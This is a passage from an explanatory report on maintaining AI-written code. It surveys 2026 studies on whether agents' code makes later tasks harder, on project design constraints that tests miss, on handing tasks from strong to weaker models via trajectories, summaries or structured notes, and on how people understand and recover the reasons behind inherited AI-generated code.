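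If the odds are 3 to 2 (60%) that the human copy was the one that worked, multiplying them by 1.83 gives 5.49 to 2, or about 73%. The regression leaves out every task that a model solved on both copies or on neither, so the result doesn't mean that failure in general becomes 1.83 times as likely.

The odds were also 1.88 times as high when the follow-on patch added more code on the agent's copy than on the human one, although the interval barely excludes no effect. Easier tasks favored the human copy too. All the features together explained only a small part of the variation.

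The result for static metrics doesn't prove that complexity is harmless, because the interval for cyclomatic complexity, 0.53 to 1.61, includes sizable effects in either direction. Longer functions also tend to have more branches, which makes it hard to separate the metrics' effects in one regression. Still, other evidence also suggests that these metrics are weak predictors. Erosion hardly predicted the next failure in SlopCodeBench. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an analysis of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics added little information beyond code size. It also cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings by human readers. In that meta-analysis, cognitive complexity, which penalizes nested branches, correlated with how long people took to understand code and how clear they found it, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

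The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro assigned the labels for changed input and error behavior. A human auditor confirmed its classification in 48 of 50 sampled cases but could see the model's answer first. With a second model as judge, the odds ratio was 1.70.

The paper's examples resemble the invented port function. In one, a human-written Go function stored the latest heartbeat (a regular signal that a system is still running) when there was no error. The agent's version returned without storing it, and after the follow-on change the program reported an empty date. In another, in TypeScript, the agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the original lacked. Clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine tests for the follow-on issue failed.

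In 262 cases, only the human copy worked and the agent's functions differed from the human's in more than style. Agents' follow-on patches left that difference unchanged in 85.9% of these cases. The judge traced the failing test to the difference in only 20.6% and found the failure unrelated in 74.4%, which Patel and colleagues have not explained. Changed input and error behavior is the most promising explanation they found, but it accounts for a minority of the failures.

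### How far to trust the comparison

Patel and colleagues ran each model once per copy, so some results differ by chance. Chance alone should favor the two copies about equally, so a split of 64% to 36% over 454 cases is hard to explain that way. Chance explains the small differences in single cells of the table much better.

The filter on the agent's functions could also bias the results. Patel and colleagues say it kept a large majority of tasks, but their full results list only 754 of the 1,377 tasks for MiniMax and 704 for GLM. The missing tasks include those where the agent's functions failed the existing tests, which skews the comparison toward the agents' better code. The filter also removed tasks where the agent solved the follow-on issue early, and its code may have been especially good in those.

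The descriptions given to the agents may have caused some of the changed behavior. The paper's sample description, for a function that joins two matrices, lists an error that the function should raise if their shapes don't match, but none of the description's implementation steps raises it. An agent could respond to the listed error by adding a check that the human code never had.

The follow-on tests also come from the projects' human developers. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI warns that such tests can be too strict because developers write them to check one specific change, so the follow-on tests may favor the human copy. This is partly fair for an existing project, since other code may rely on the original behavior. But a program that a model builds from scratch has no human original to depart from.

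All four models are now old. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two newer ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in five coding systems. Its benchmark has 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. An agent attempts each later change twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once building on its own.

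Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own earlier code. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code was already failing earlier tests, and the next session almost never repaired it. One agent wrote code that lost the line endings when it split a text into lines. It reused that code in the next task and failed again.

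When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (interval −0.5 to 6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave is mainly failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain. This is the strongest evidence against CodeThread's conclusion, but the two results may be compatible. On the new task alone, Pan and colleagues' estimate is −1.1 points, and the interval extends to −3.8, which is close to CodeThread's average loss on bug fixes. More than a quarter of their later tasks are also functionally independent of the earlier ones, so hidden differences have less chance to affect the results.

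In one benchmark example, an agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has a function called xrange. The developer had defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the calls that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later, during an unrelated task, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because new code from the project's history used xrange. The benchmark is partly responsible for this failure, because a developer working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name at once.

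Neither experiment had human maintainers carry out the later task. Records of merged code (changes that a project has accepted) give indirect evidence of how people cope. According to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), lines written by agents survive about as long as human lines but receive bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. People make more than half of those fixes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found differences between agents. Within 90 days, projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. Reversal rates for the other three agents were indistinguishable from the human rate.

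*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, 2026) looked for changes that could break code written for the earlier version, and here too the results varied by type of work. Agents made such changes less often than people overall, in 3.45% of their proposals, but the agents' rate rose to 6.72% for refactoring and 9.35% for routine chores. Reviewers had already filtered the merged code in the other two studies, and people may give agents different tasks, so none of the three studies isolates the effect of who wrote the code.

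### Project rules that the tests leave out

A patch can also pass its tests and still break a rule that the project's developers follow. For example, database queries in Django, a Python web framework, were producing duplicates, and an early patch tried to fix this by calling a function named distinct(). The patch passed all the tests and the developers accepted it, but they reversed it when they found that it didn't handle duplicates correctly with the PostgreSQL database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, which used distinct() again and passed all the benchmark's tests.

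Yu and colleagues call such rules design constraints. They used language models to extract the constraints from developers' discussions of proposed changes, and human annotators checked which constraints applied to which issues. The resulting benchmark has 495 issues from six projects and 1,787 constraints. Three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies each constraint, violates it or falls outside its scope. Human experts agreed with 80.8% of the verdicts they checked.

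On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tests in about 70% to 77% of cases. But only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied every constraint that applied, while 36% to 43% violated at least one, and no constraint applied to the rest. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints, with an association of at most 0.12 for any agent on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

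Django's function for locking a file should catch only BlockingIOError, which means that the file is already locked. An agent's code caught every OSError, a broader class that includes many unrelated failures, so a caller could mistake one of those failures for a locked file.

These rates lack a human baseline. Yu and colleagues noticed that some patches the developers had accepted also broke relevant constraints, but don't report how many. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing agent patches they reviewed. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise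 their work after feedback.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the language-model judges with executable tests. Each of its 303 repair tasks has one set of tests for the bug and another for a rule adapted from real code reviews. Half the rules concern error behavior. In one task, the program must reject an unsupported type of data, and the rule is that the error message must name the type.

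In tests by He et al., four models produced 644 repairs that fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34%) broke a rule stated in the instructions. The rate for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, was 29.5%. Rates are probably lower in ordinary work, because He et al. kept only tasks where a natural-looking repair breaks the rule.

They also ran the tasks without stating the rule. With the rule stated, GPT-5.5 both fixed the bug and followed the rule on 52.8% of tasks, up from 41.3%. The weaker models gained less, with DeepSeek V4 Flash up 4.9 points, GPT-5.4 mini up 3.3 and GPT-4o mini up 1.0. GPT-5.4 mini followed the rule more often when it was stated, but the share of bugs it fixed fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may have steered models away from simpler repairs that would have worked, though each model had only one attempt per task in each condition.

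## What a weaker model needs to continue a stronger model's work

In the tests by He and colleagues, stating a project's rule in advance helped the strongest model most. That is discouraging for handovers, because the successor is often weaker than the builder, but the builder can leave its successor much more than a rule.

The successor gets at least the files. It may also get the full trajectory, a summary of it, or a structured note (a form with fixed fields for details like the latest test results). Either the builder or the successor can write the summary.

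Fable tried to put Python's standard library in a zip file and failed, but the files show no trace of the attempt. The trajectory contains the attempt and the error, mixed in with everything else the model did that day. A summary mentions the attempt if its writer thought it mattered, and a structured note with a field for failures is more likely to mention it.

The builder has to write its handover summary or note before it becomes unavailable. A successor can write its own summary years later, but only if somebody kept the trajectory.

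### Passing a task from a strong model to a weak one

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) compares all of these except the structured note, using the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A strong model starts each task and a weaker model from the same company finishes it. The pairs are Claude Opus 4.7 with Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna. The strong model's edits always stay in place. In the files-alone condition, the weaker model gets the original task and a message saying that a previous agent worked on it and that any file changes are still there.

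Because tasks differ in length, Ganz and colleagues set seven switch points relative to how long the strong model usually takes. At the 25th percentile, for example, the strong model hands over at the step by which a quarter of its runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended. The switch points range from the 5th to the 50th percentile, or after 8 to 23 steps for Opus on medium-difficulty tasks. The comparison excludes tasks the strong model finished before the switch.

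Their main measure is quality recovery, the share of the strong model's advantage that the successor keeps:

quality recovery = (pass rate after the handover − weak model's pass rate alone) ÷ (strong model's pass rate alone − weak model's pass rate alone)

A value of 0% means the successor did no better than if it had done the whole task itself, and 100% means it did as well as the strong model.

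| What the successor received | Opus to Haiku: pass rate | Quality recovery | Sol to Luna: pass rate | Quality recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Files alone | 60.9% | 28% | 75.4% | 53% |
| Files and successor's summary | 63.7% | 42% | 80.4% | 75% |
| Files and builder's summary | 66.8% | 56% | 79.8% | 72% |
| Files and full trajectory | 65.6% | 50% | 81.0% | 79% |
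| Strong model alone | 75.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |

With the full trajectory, Haiku gained 65.6 − 54.6 = 11.0 points out of a possible 75.8 − 54.6 = 21.2, or 52%. The table gives 50% because Ganz and colleagues calculate the recovery at each of the seven switch points and then average the results, whereas the 52% comes from pass rates that are already averages. Suppose a successor recovers 2 points of a 10-point gap at one switch point (20%) and 18 points of a 30-point gap at another (60%). Its average recovery is 40%, but dividing its average gain of 10 points by the average gap of 20 gives 50%.

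The files alone preserved a good part of the strong model's advantage, but adding some account of the work preserved more. Removing the trajectory lowered the pass rate by 4.7 points for the Claude pair (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.3) and by 5.6 points for the GPT pair, whose interval also excludes zero. After the handover, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps with the files alone as with the builder's summary, and Luna took twice as many, probably because they had to rediscover what the strong model had already found.

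It is much less clear which account is best. Haiku did 3.0 points better with Opus's summaries than with its own (interval 1.1 to 5.1), but the GPT pair showed no such advantage. Ganz and colleagues don't draw a general conclusion about who should write the summary. If the GPT result is typical, losing the builder before it has written a summary does little harm as long as the trajectory is saved.

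On the easiest tasks, Haiku did slightly worse starting from Opus's unexplained edits (72.8%) than doing the whole task itself (75.0%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but unexplained, half-finished work could plausibly be worse than no work at all.

### Why a strong successor is better off without the trajectory

Ganz and colleagues also tested the reverse handover, in which the weak model starts and the strong one finishes. The strong model did worse with the full trajectory than with the files alone. Opus recovered 47% of the gap between the two models when it received Haiku's trajectory and 64% when it received only Haiku's files. For the GPT pair, the figures were 36% and 84%. Opus did better still when it also discarded Haiku's edits and started again, solving 79.2% of the tasks instead of 69.2%. Starting again cost $0.90 per task, including Haiku's discarded work, compared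 with $1.61 for continuing from the full trajectory.

One explanation is anchoring, in which a model follows earlier work too closely. A strong model that reads a weak model's trajectory may adopt its mistakes, while a weak model that reads a strong model's trajectory gets a better approach than it would have found itself. When Ganz and colleagues told the strong model, Opus, that a different model had done the earlier work, recovery rose only from 48% to 55%, still below the 64% it reached without the trajectory.

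Experiments on conversations support this explanation. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early turns and another write only the last. In a test where models had to follow instructions that accumulated over three turns, GPT-5 nano succeeded 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded about 8 points less often after turns by GPT-5 nano. In a second test, about a passage of text, DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower after earlier answers by GPT-5 nano, even though it could still check the passage. Khraishi and colleagues suspect that models sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of going back to the source.

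A weak model might also benefit from a strong model's trajectory by copying a solution it contains. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested this on contest mathematics by giving small models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning. When the small models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point, so they were building on partial work. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect with as little as 20% of the stronger model's reasoning. Contest problems have a single short answer and codebases don't, so these results only suggest how a trajectory might help a weak coding agent.

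The reversal matters when weak successors maintain an artifact until a stronger model arrives. The new model should probably read the original builder's trajectory if the two are of similar strength, but for later patches made by weaker models, it should probably start from the files alone.

### How much work a note saves

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the effort a successor spends rediscovering what the builder knew. The builder, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, worked on 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. They interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. All 75 tasks reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 interruption points.

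Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 each took over from every point as successors. At each point, a successor made four separate attempts, one with the files alone, one with the full trajectory, one with a summary and one with a structured note. All the prompts included an instruction to treat the earlier agent's account as historical notes to check. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of agent events, which are the model's actions and the results it gets back.

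| Successor | Files alone | Full trajectory | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Any account of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59%. It also cut the text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%, although these figures don't include the work of writing the notes. In a further experiment in which all three models served as builders, providing the full trajectory reduced the number of events in all nine pairings.

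The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The full trajectory raised the solve rate significantly for every successor, but the summary and the structured note did so only for Devstral, which had the lowest solve rate when given only the files. Devstral's case is also the closest to a weaker model continuing a stronger model's work.

The summaries helped Devstral mainly by keeping it from breaking finished work. At 61 of the 181 interruption points, Qwen's code already solved the task. The paper's percentages imply that Devstral ended with a correct solution in 47 of those 61 cases when given only the files, and in 60 when also given a summary. Those 13 additional cases make up most of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries. On the 110 tasks that still needed work, the summary raised its solve rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%, while the structured note raised it to 20.9% and the full trajectory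 to 24.5%. Most of a maintained program already works, so a note that keeps a weak successor from breaking it is useful even if the successor solves few new problems.

### What belongs in the note

The structured note in *Handoff Debt* has 14 fields:

- Software fills in seven of them from the logs and files. They cover the state of the changes, the source files changed, any other files left behind, the test outcome after the latest change, the last test command, the evidence from that test, and a label for whether the task is finished.
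- A model fills in the other seven, which are its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the evidence observed, failures and error messages, remaining uncertainty, notes on what to undo, and the recommended next action.

The note is for someone who will finish the task today. It has no field for rejected alternatives or the reasons behind a design, which longer-lasting formats such as decision records are meant to preserve.

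No format worked best on every task. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the structured note led to a solution. It described the bug, the relevant test and the builder's doubts about its own partial fix. In another Sphinx task, only the full trajectory worked. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the trajectory and the summary both worked, but the structured note left the test results unclear, and the successor failed. KC and Budathoki also saw successors follow a mistaken interpretation in the notes without rechecking the code.

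The main drawback of the full trajectory is its length. For single, interrupted tasks, the median opening prompt was 87,000 characters with the trajectory and about 10,000 with either kind of note. A program like Carlini's compiler, which took nearly 2,000 sessions to write, would have far too much history for a successor to read at once.

If the whole history doesn't fit, a selection from all of it is usually better than the most recent part. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models either a structured note drawn from the whole history or the end of the transcript, cut to the same length. All six were better at finding the relevant code with the note. In 217 of the 300 code-finding tasks, the transcript named a relevant file, but only before the recent part. Five of the six also scored higher with the note when continuing unfinished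 work, while Kimi K2's average fell. On those tasks, all six scored higher with the complete history than with the note, so the note's structure may help less than its wider coverage.

A fixed form can also prompt the builder to report things it tends to leave out. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined the tickets that coding agents write when they need a person's help. A useful ticket has to state what is blocking the agent, what it has done so far, what help it needs, and how to tell that work can resume. Almost every ticket covered the blocker, the request and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. Software can fill part of that gap, since it can easily extract changed files and test results from the logs.

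### When a smaller model can take over

The timing of the handover also matters. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this timing on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, and on Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line work. Their main successor model, Qwen3.8-27B, is small enough to run on a workstation and solves only 29.2% of the DeepSWE tasks by itself.

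Kimi K3 alone solves 73.5% of the tasks. When it handed over to Qwen after 45% of its usual steps, the two together solved 72.6%, a quality recovery of about 98%. GLM-5.3 could hand over after 30% of its steps without loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol could after 60%, losing less than one point. These are favorable handover points chosen from six for each pair, and the scores are noisy. The paper reports 61.1% for GLM-5.3 at its highest effort setting in one place and 69.0% in another.

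To find out what made the difference, Li, Jiang and colleagues looked at tasks where Qwen failed after an earlier handover and succeeded after the next one. They found three recurring signs that a task was ready:

- A substantial implementation or other required product exists. A plan is not enough.
- Someone has run, tested or inspected it and obtained feedback relevant to the task.
- The remaining work is narrow, such as repairing a known fault, checking the result or preparing the final output.

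In one task, Sol had written an implementation and tests, but quoted file paths still failed if they contained spaces. When Qwen took over at that point, it left the bug in place. When Sol instead worked a little longer before handing over, it reproduced and fixed the bug, and Qwen could then finish the task. The code doesn't have to work at the handover. In a file-compression task, GLM's encoder was still wrong, but GLM had traced the fault to how the program handled the first piece of data. Qwen rewrote the encoder and passed. It had failed when it took over from an earlier point, with only an unexplained crash to go on.

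Strong models are poor at deciding when to hand over their work. When instructed to hand over once they saw these signs, Kimi K3 never did, and GLM-5.3 did so in only 6 of 113 tasks. Sol handed over every time, but the pair solved 62.8% of the tasks, against 68.1% for Sol alone. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model, AgentBaton, to monitor the strong model's work and decide when to hand over. Across 11 pairs of models and both benchmarks, it cut costs by an average of 65.9%. Accuracy improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value in 12 of the 22 combinations. It fell by more in the other 10, including Sol with Qwen, which solved 60.2% of the DeepSWE tasks.

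If a company or government withdraws the builder without warning, the builder can't wait for the right moment to hand over its work. The best precaution is to get a working, tested version early and keep the unfinished part small. The three signs could also help sort maintenance requests after the builder has gone. A bug with a failing test that points to one function suits a weak successor much better than a request that needs a new design.

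The experiments also compared putting the trajectory in the successor's context with giving the successor a log file it could search. When Kimi K3 handed over DeepSWE tasks to Qwen after 30% of its steps, the pair solved 69.9% with the trajectory in context and 56.6% with the log file. GLM-5.3 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. With Sol, the log file did slightly better, perhaps because Sol's trajectory doesn't include its full reasoning, so the successor gained less from having it in context. Users of such a model can save every message and command and still lack much of the reasoning that a weaker successor could have used.

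When Qwen started a task and a stronger model finished it, the log file usually worked better. This fits *The Handoff Tax*, which found that strong models benefit from seeing less of a weak model's work.

### From an interrupted task to maintenance months later

*The Handoff Tax*, *Handoff Debt* and *AgentBaton* all study interrupted tasks small enough to finish in one session. The successor takes over at once, finds the files as the builder left them, and works toward a goal the builder already knew. A maintainer months later has a new request, and other people or models may have changed the files. None of the three experiments shows whether a note still helps then. The sequences of changes used by Pan and colleagues are closer to maintenance, but they include no weaker successor or handover notes. Giving the later changes to a weaker model, with and without the builder's notes, would fill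 much of this gap and could also serve as an acceptance test for a builder's work.

A smaller experiment by Ganz and colleagues suggests that a builder's advantage carries over less well when requirements arrive late. They used 535 chat tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one at a time, with the last one coming after the handover. When Haiku took over from Opus with the full conversation to read, it recovered only 31% of Opus's advantage. When Opus took over from Haiku, it recovered 86%. The last model has to solve the complete problem, and a maintainer with a new feature request is in a similar position. The tasks were short and involved no codebase, so the percentages themselves may not apply to software maintenance.

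Long-lived artifacts also pass through several successors, each of which may update the last one's notes. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested such chains in 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested learned less in the chain, which by the end had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

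The loss arose mainly because some rules become apparent only over several rounds, while each writer had seen just one round and the previous note. The length limit mattered less, since a short note could be enough: with a 300-character note by the world's designer, even the weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of rounds, against 0.6% without a note. Asking writers for evidence, or for a ledger of what was confirmed and what was still open, changed little. Letting each writer read the full record of all earlier rounds helped. On the worlds where the loss was largest, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two stronger of the three models compared, although the notes were no longer than before.

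A model that understands the program it built can put more into a note than Liu's players could. But evidence of a fault that shows up only across several repairs by different successors is the kind of information these chains lost. Maintainers should therefore keep the original trajectories and write each new summary from them, instead of revising the previous summary.

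## How people take over AI-written code they do not understand

The successors in the handover experiments were all models. If no suitable model is available, or the change is too risky to leave to one, a person has to take over. People read code far more slowly than models do, but they can ask a customer what a contract says.

### Extending code that someone else wrote with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how people take over AI-assisted code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, other developers received this code at random and extended it without AI. Nearly all of the 151 people who finished a task were professional programmers. Of the 75 developers in the second phase, 40 extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended code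 written without AI.

| Successors' results | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean code quality (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 successors to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With 75, they had only about a 57% chance of detecting one. Nearly half of the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

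The results also leave out anyone who tried and failed to extend the inherited code. Borg and colleagues assigned 225 people to the second phase but counted only the 75 whose extensions passed the acceptance tests. Many of the others may never have started, as happened in the first phase.

The experiment took place in late 2024. Most participants used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody gave the whole task to an agent, though one developer let a tool called Cline do most of the work. The resulting program had 3,094 added lines and the best quality and test coverage scores of the first phase. No successor submitted a working extension of it, but this may not show that it was hard to extend, since 24 of the first-phase programs had no successor either.

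The evidence on code that agents wrote mostly alone comes from public repositories. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that none of the five agents it followed produced code that needed more maintenance per line than human code over 90 days. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that files written by agents changed less often than human files, and that people did about 83% of the maintenance on them. Fewer changes could mean that the code is stable, that few people use it, or that maintainers avoid code they find hard to understand.

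### What people know about code a model wrote for them

The person who directed the model is often still there after the model is gone. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much such a person knows about the code. Each of the 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and developers, wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model. For a third method, they read only the task description. The experimenter then planted four or five errors in each of the two written methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

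| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the chat model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

Participants understood code somewhat less well when they had used the model to write it, and much less well when they had no part in the work. A company that loses the model should therefore try to keep the people who prompted it. Some of their advantage came from memory, since participants said they recognized 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original. Memory fades, so the gap might be smaller a year later. The experiment can't show whether unfamiliar AI code is harder to read than unfamiliar human code, because most of the unseen solutions came from a language model. One participant praised such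 a solution as typical of easier, human-written code.

Participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code took longer to find errors. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One of them was satisfied that the tests passed and added, "That's a problem for my future self."

With an agent, people can do even less of the work themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. When asked about their own code afterwards, agent users identified the purpose of a piece of code 63% of the time, against 86% for chatbot users. They correctly picked which of two equivalent snippets was theirs 59% of the time,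 against 96%. But the two groups were about equally good at predicting what a change to the code would do (74% against 75%), which is closer to what a maintainer needs.

The students then had to add a reset button, colors and a new way to win, this time without the agent. The two groups did about equally well, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to two effects that cancel out. Agent users started from code that met more of the original requirements, which raised their score on the extension by an estimated 18 percentage points, but their weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. These estimates come from a statistical model of a small sample. If they are roughly right, someone who inherits working code may be able to extend it without understanding it well, at least when the program is small and the changes are simple.

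Test results are a poor measure of how well a person understands AI-written code. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers using coding agents, one participant's program passed 112 tests, but the participant scored 0 for understanding and had not really looked at any files. Another participant scored 10 with a program that passed only 31 tests. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that people working on existing codebases with GitHub Copilot finished faster and passed more tests, but showed no detectable gain in comprehension.

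Relying on AI may also weaken the general skills a successor needs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial by Anthropic researchers in which 52 developers completed two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper itself gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The largest gap was on debugging questions. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

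Scores varied widely among people who used the assistant. The four who delegated all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%, but that sample is too small to prove much. The trial tested how well people learn a library rather than how well they take over a program. Still, a successor has to debug unfamiliar code and can't get practice at it from a model that is no longer available.

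Teams sometimes put off understanding AI-written code on purpose. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting working code before they could explain it, then asking the AI to fix any bugs in it. This works while the AI is available, but each repair makes the team more dependent on it.

### Recovering the reasons

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 articles and other sources by practitioners about people losing their understanding of code. The sources offer plenty of advice on rebuilding that understanding, but the review concludes that researchers still have to test whether the advice works. Most of the methods below come from long experience with old code written by humans.

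Suppose a company inherits this invented function, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def order_price(quantity, unit_price, customer):
    total = quantity * unit_price
    if quantity >= 100:
        total = total * 90 // 100
    if customer.startswith("K") and quantity == 144:
        total = total + 500
    return total
```

Orders of 100 units or more get a 10% discount, and the `//` drops any fraction of a cent. A customer whose code begins with K pays €5 extra on an order of exactly 144 units. This rule looks like a mistake, and a maintainer tidying the code might delete it.

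A maintainer should first search the project's history. Version control shows which commit added the line, and the commit may link to a pull request (a proposed change with its discussion) or to an issue (a bug report or feature request). Here, the commit message is only "Add K surcharge". According to the linked issue, the K customers came from a company the firm had bought, and under their contracts 144 units travel in a returnable crate with a €5 deposit. The surcharge is therefore correct, but nobody in the discussion mentions orders of 288 units, which would fill two crates, so somebody has to ask the sales department about those.

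Developers on real projects scatter their reasons in much the same way. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons behind 63 commits in five open-source Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need behind it and the alternatives considered appeared more often in issues and pull requests. For example, one commit message in the networking library OkHttp said that the change dropped support for a protocol extension called ALPN. Only the linked issues and a code comment explained that the feature could crash programs on Android 4.4. One issue also listed workarounds the developers had discussed.

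Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus, which uses a language model to find sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative and then summarizes them. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences (recall), but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were relevant (precision). That is a reasonable trade for a maintainer, because skipping an irrelevant sentence takes a few seconds, while missing the one about the crate could cost money. Twelve Java programmers said the summaries were useful for understanding unfamiliar changes, but the study did not test whether the summaries would help them make better changes.

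The method needs a history to search. All five projects had human developers who discussed their work in public. An agent that builds a program alone may leave one large commit and no discussion. The best place to look is then the agent's trajectory, if anyone kept it. A maintainer can also ask another model why the line exists, but without access to the history the model can only guess, and it might give a plausible but wrong answer, such as a handling fee.

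### Recording what the code does now

If the reason for the code is lost, the maintainer can still find out what the code does. The programmer Michael Feathers described how to do this with characterization tests in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004). A characterization test records what the code currently does, whether or not anybody intended it. The maintainer writes a test with an obviously wrong expected result, such as a price of 0, and runs it. The test fails and reports the real result, which the maintainer copies into the test.

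At 200 cents each, 144 units cost 28,800 cents. The discount lowers this to 25,920, and the deposit raises it to 26,420 for a K customer. The maintainer records that figure, then does the same for 143, 145 and 288 units and for a customer outside the K group. The maintainer also tests around the discount limit and finds another oddity. An order of 99 units costs 19,800 cents, while 100 units cost only 18,000. The maintainer records both prices, even if the lower total looks like bad business, so that they can notice when a later change alters a price by accident.

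The tests should be labeled as recording observed values, which may be incorrect. Otherwise, a successor may mistake the missing deposit on 288 units for a deliberate rule. Labeling matters even more if a model writes hundreds of these tests in an afternoon, since nobody will have thought about most of the values.

Many inherited programs will need such tests before anyone can change them safely. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 public projects whose developers described them as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from their descriptions of the result they wanted. Only 52.8% had any tests, against about 90% of popular projects on GitHub. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests has risen from 42.9% in 2025 to 72.2% in late 2026.

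### Comparing, freezing and replacing

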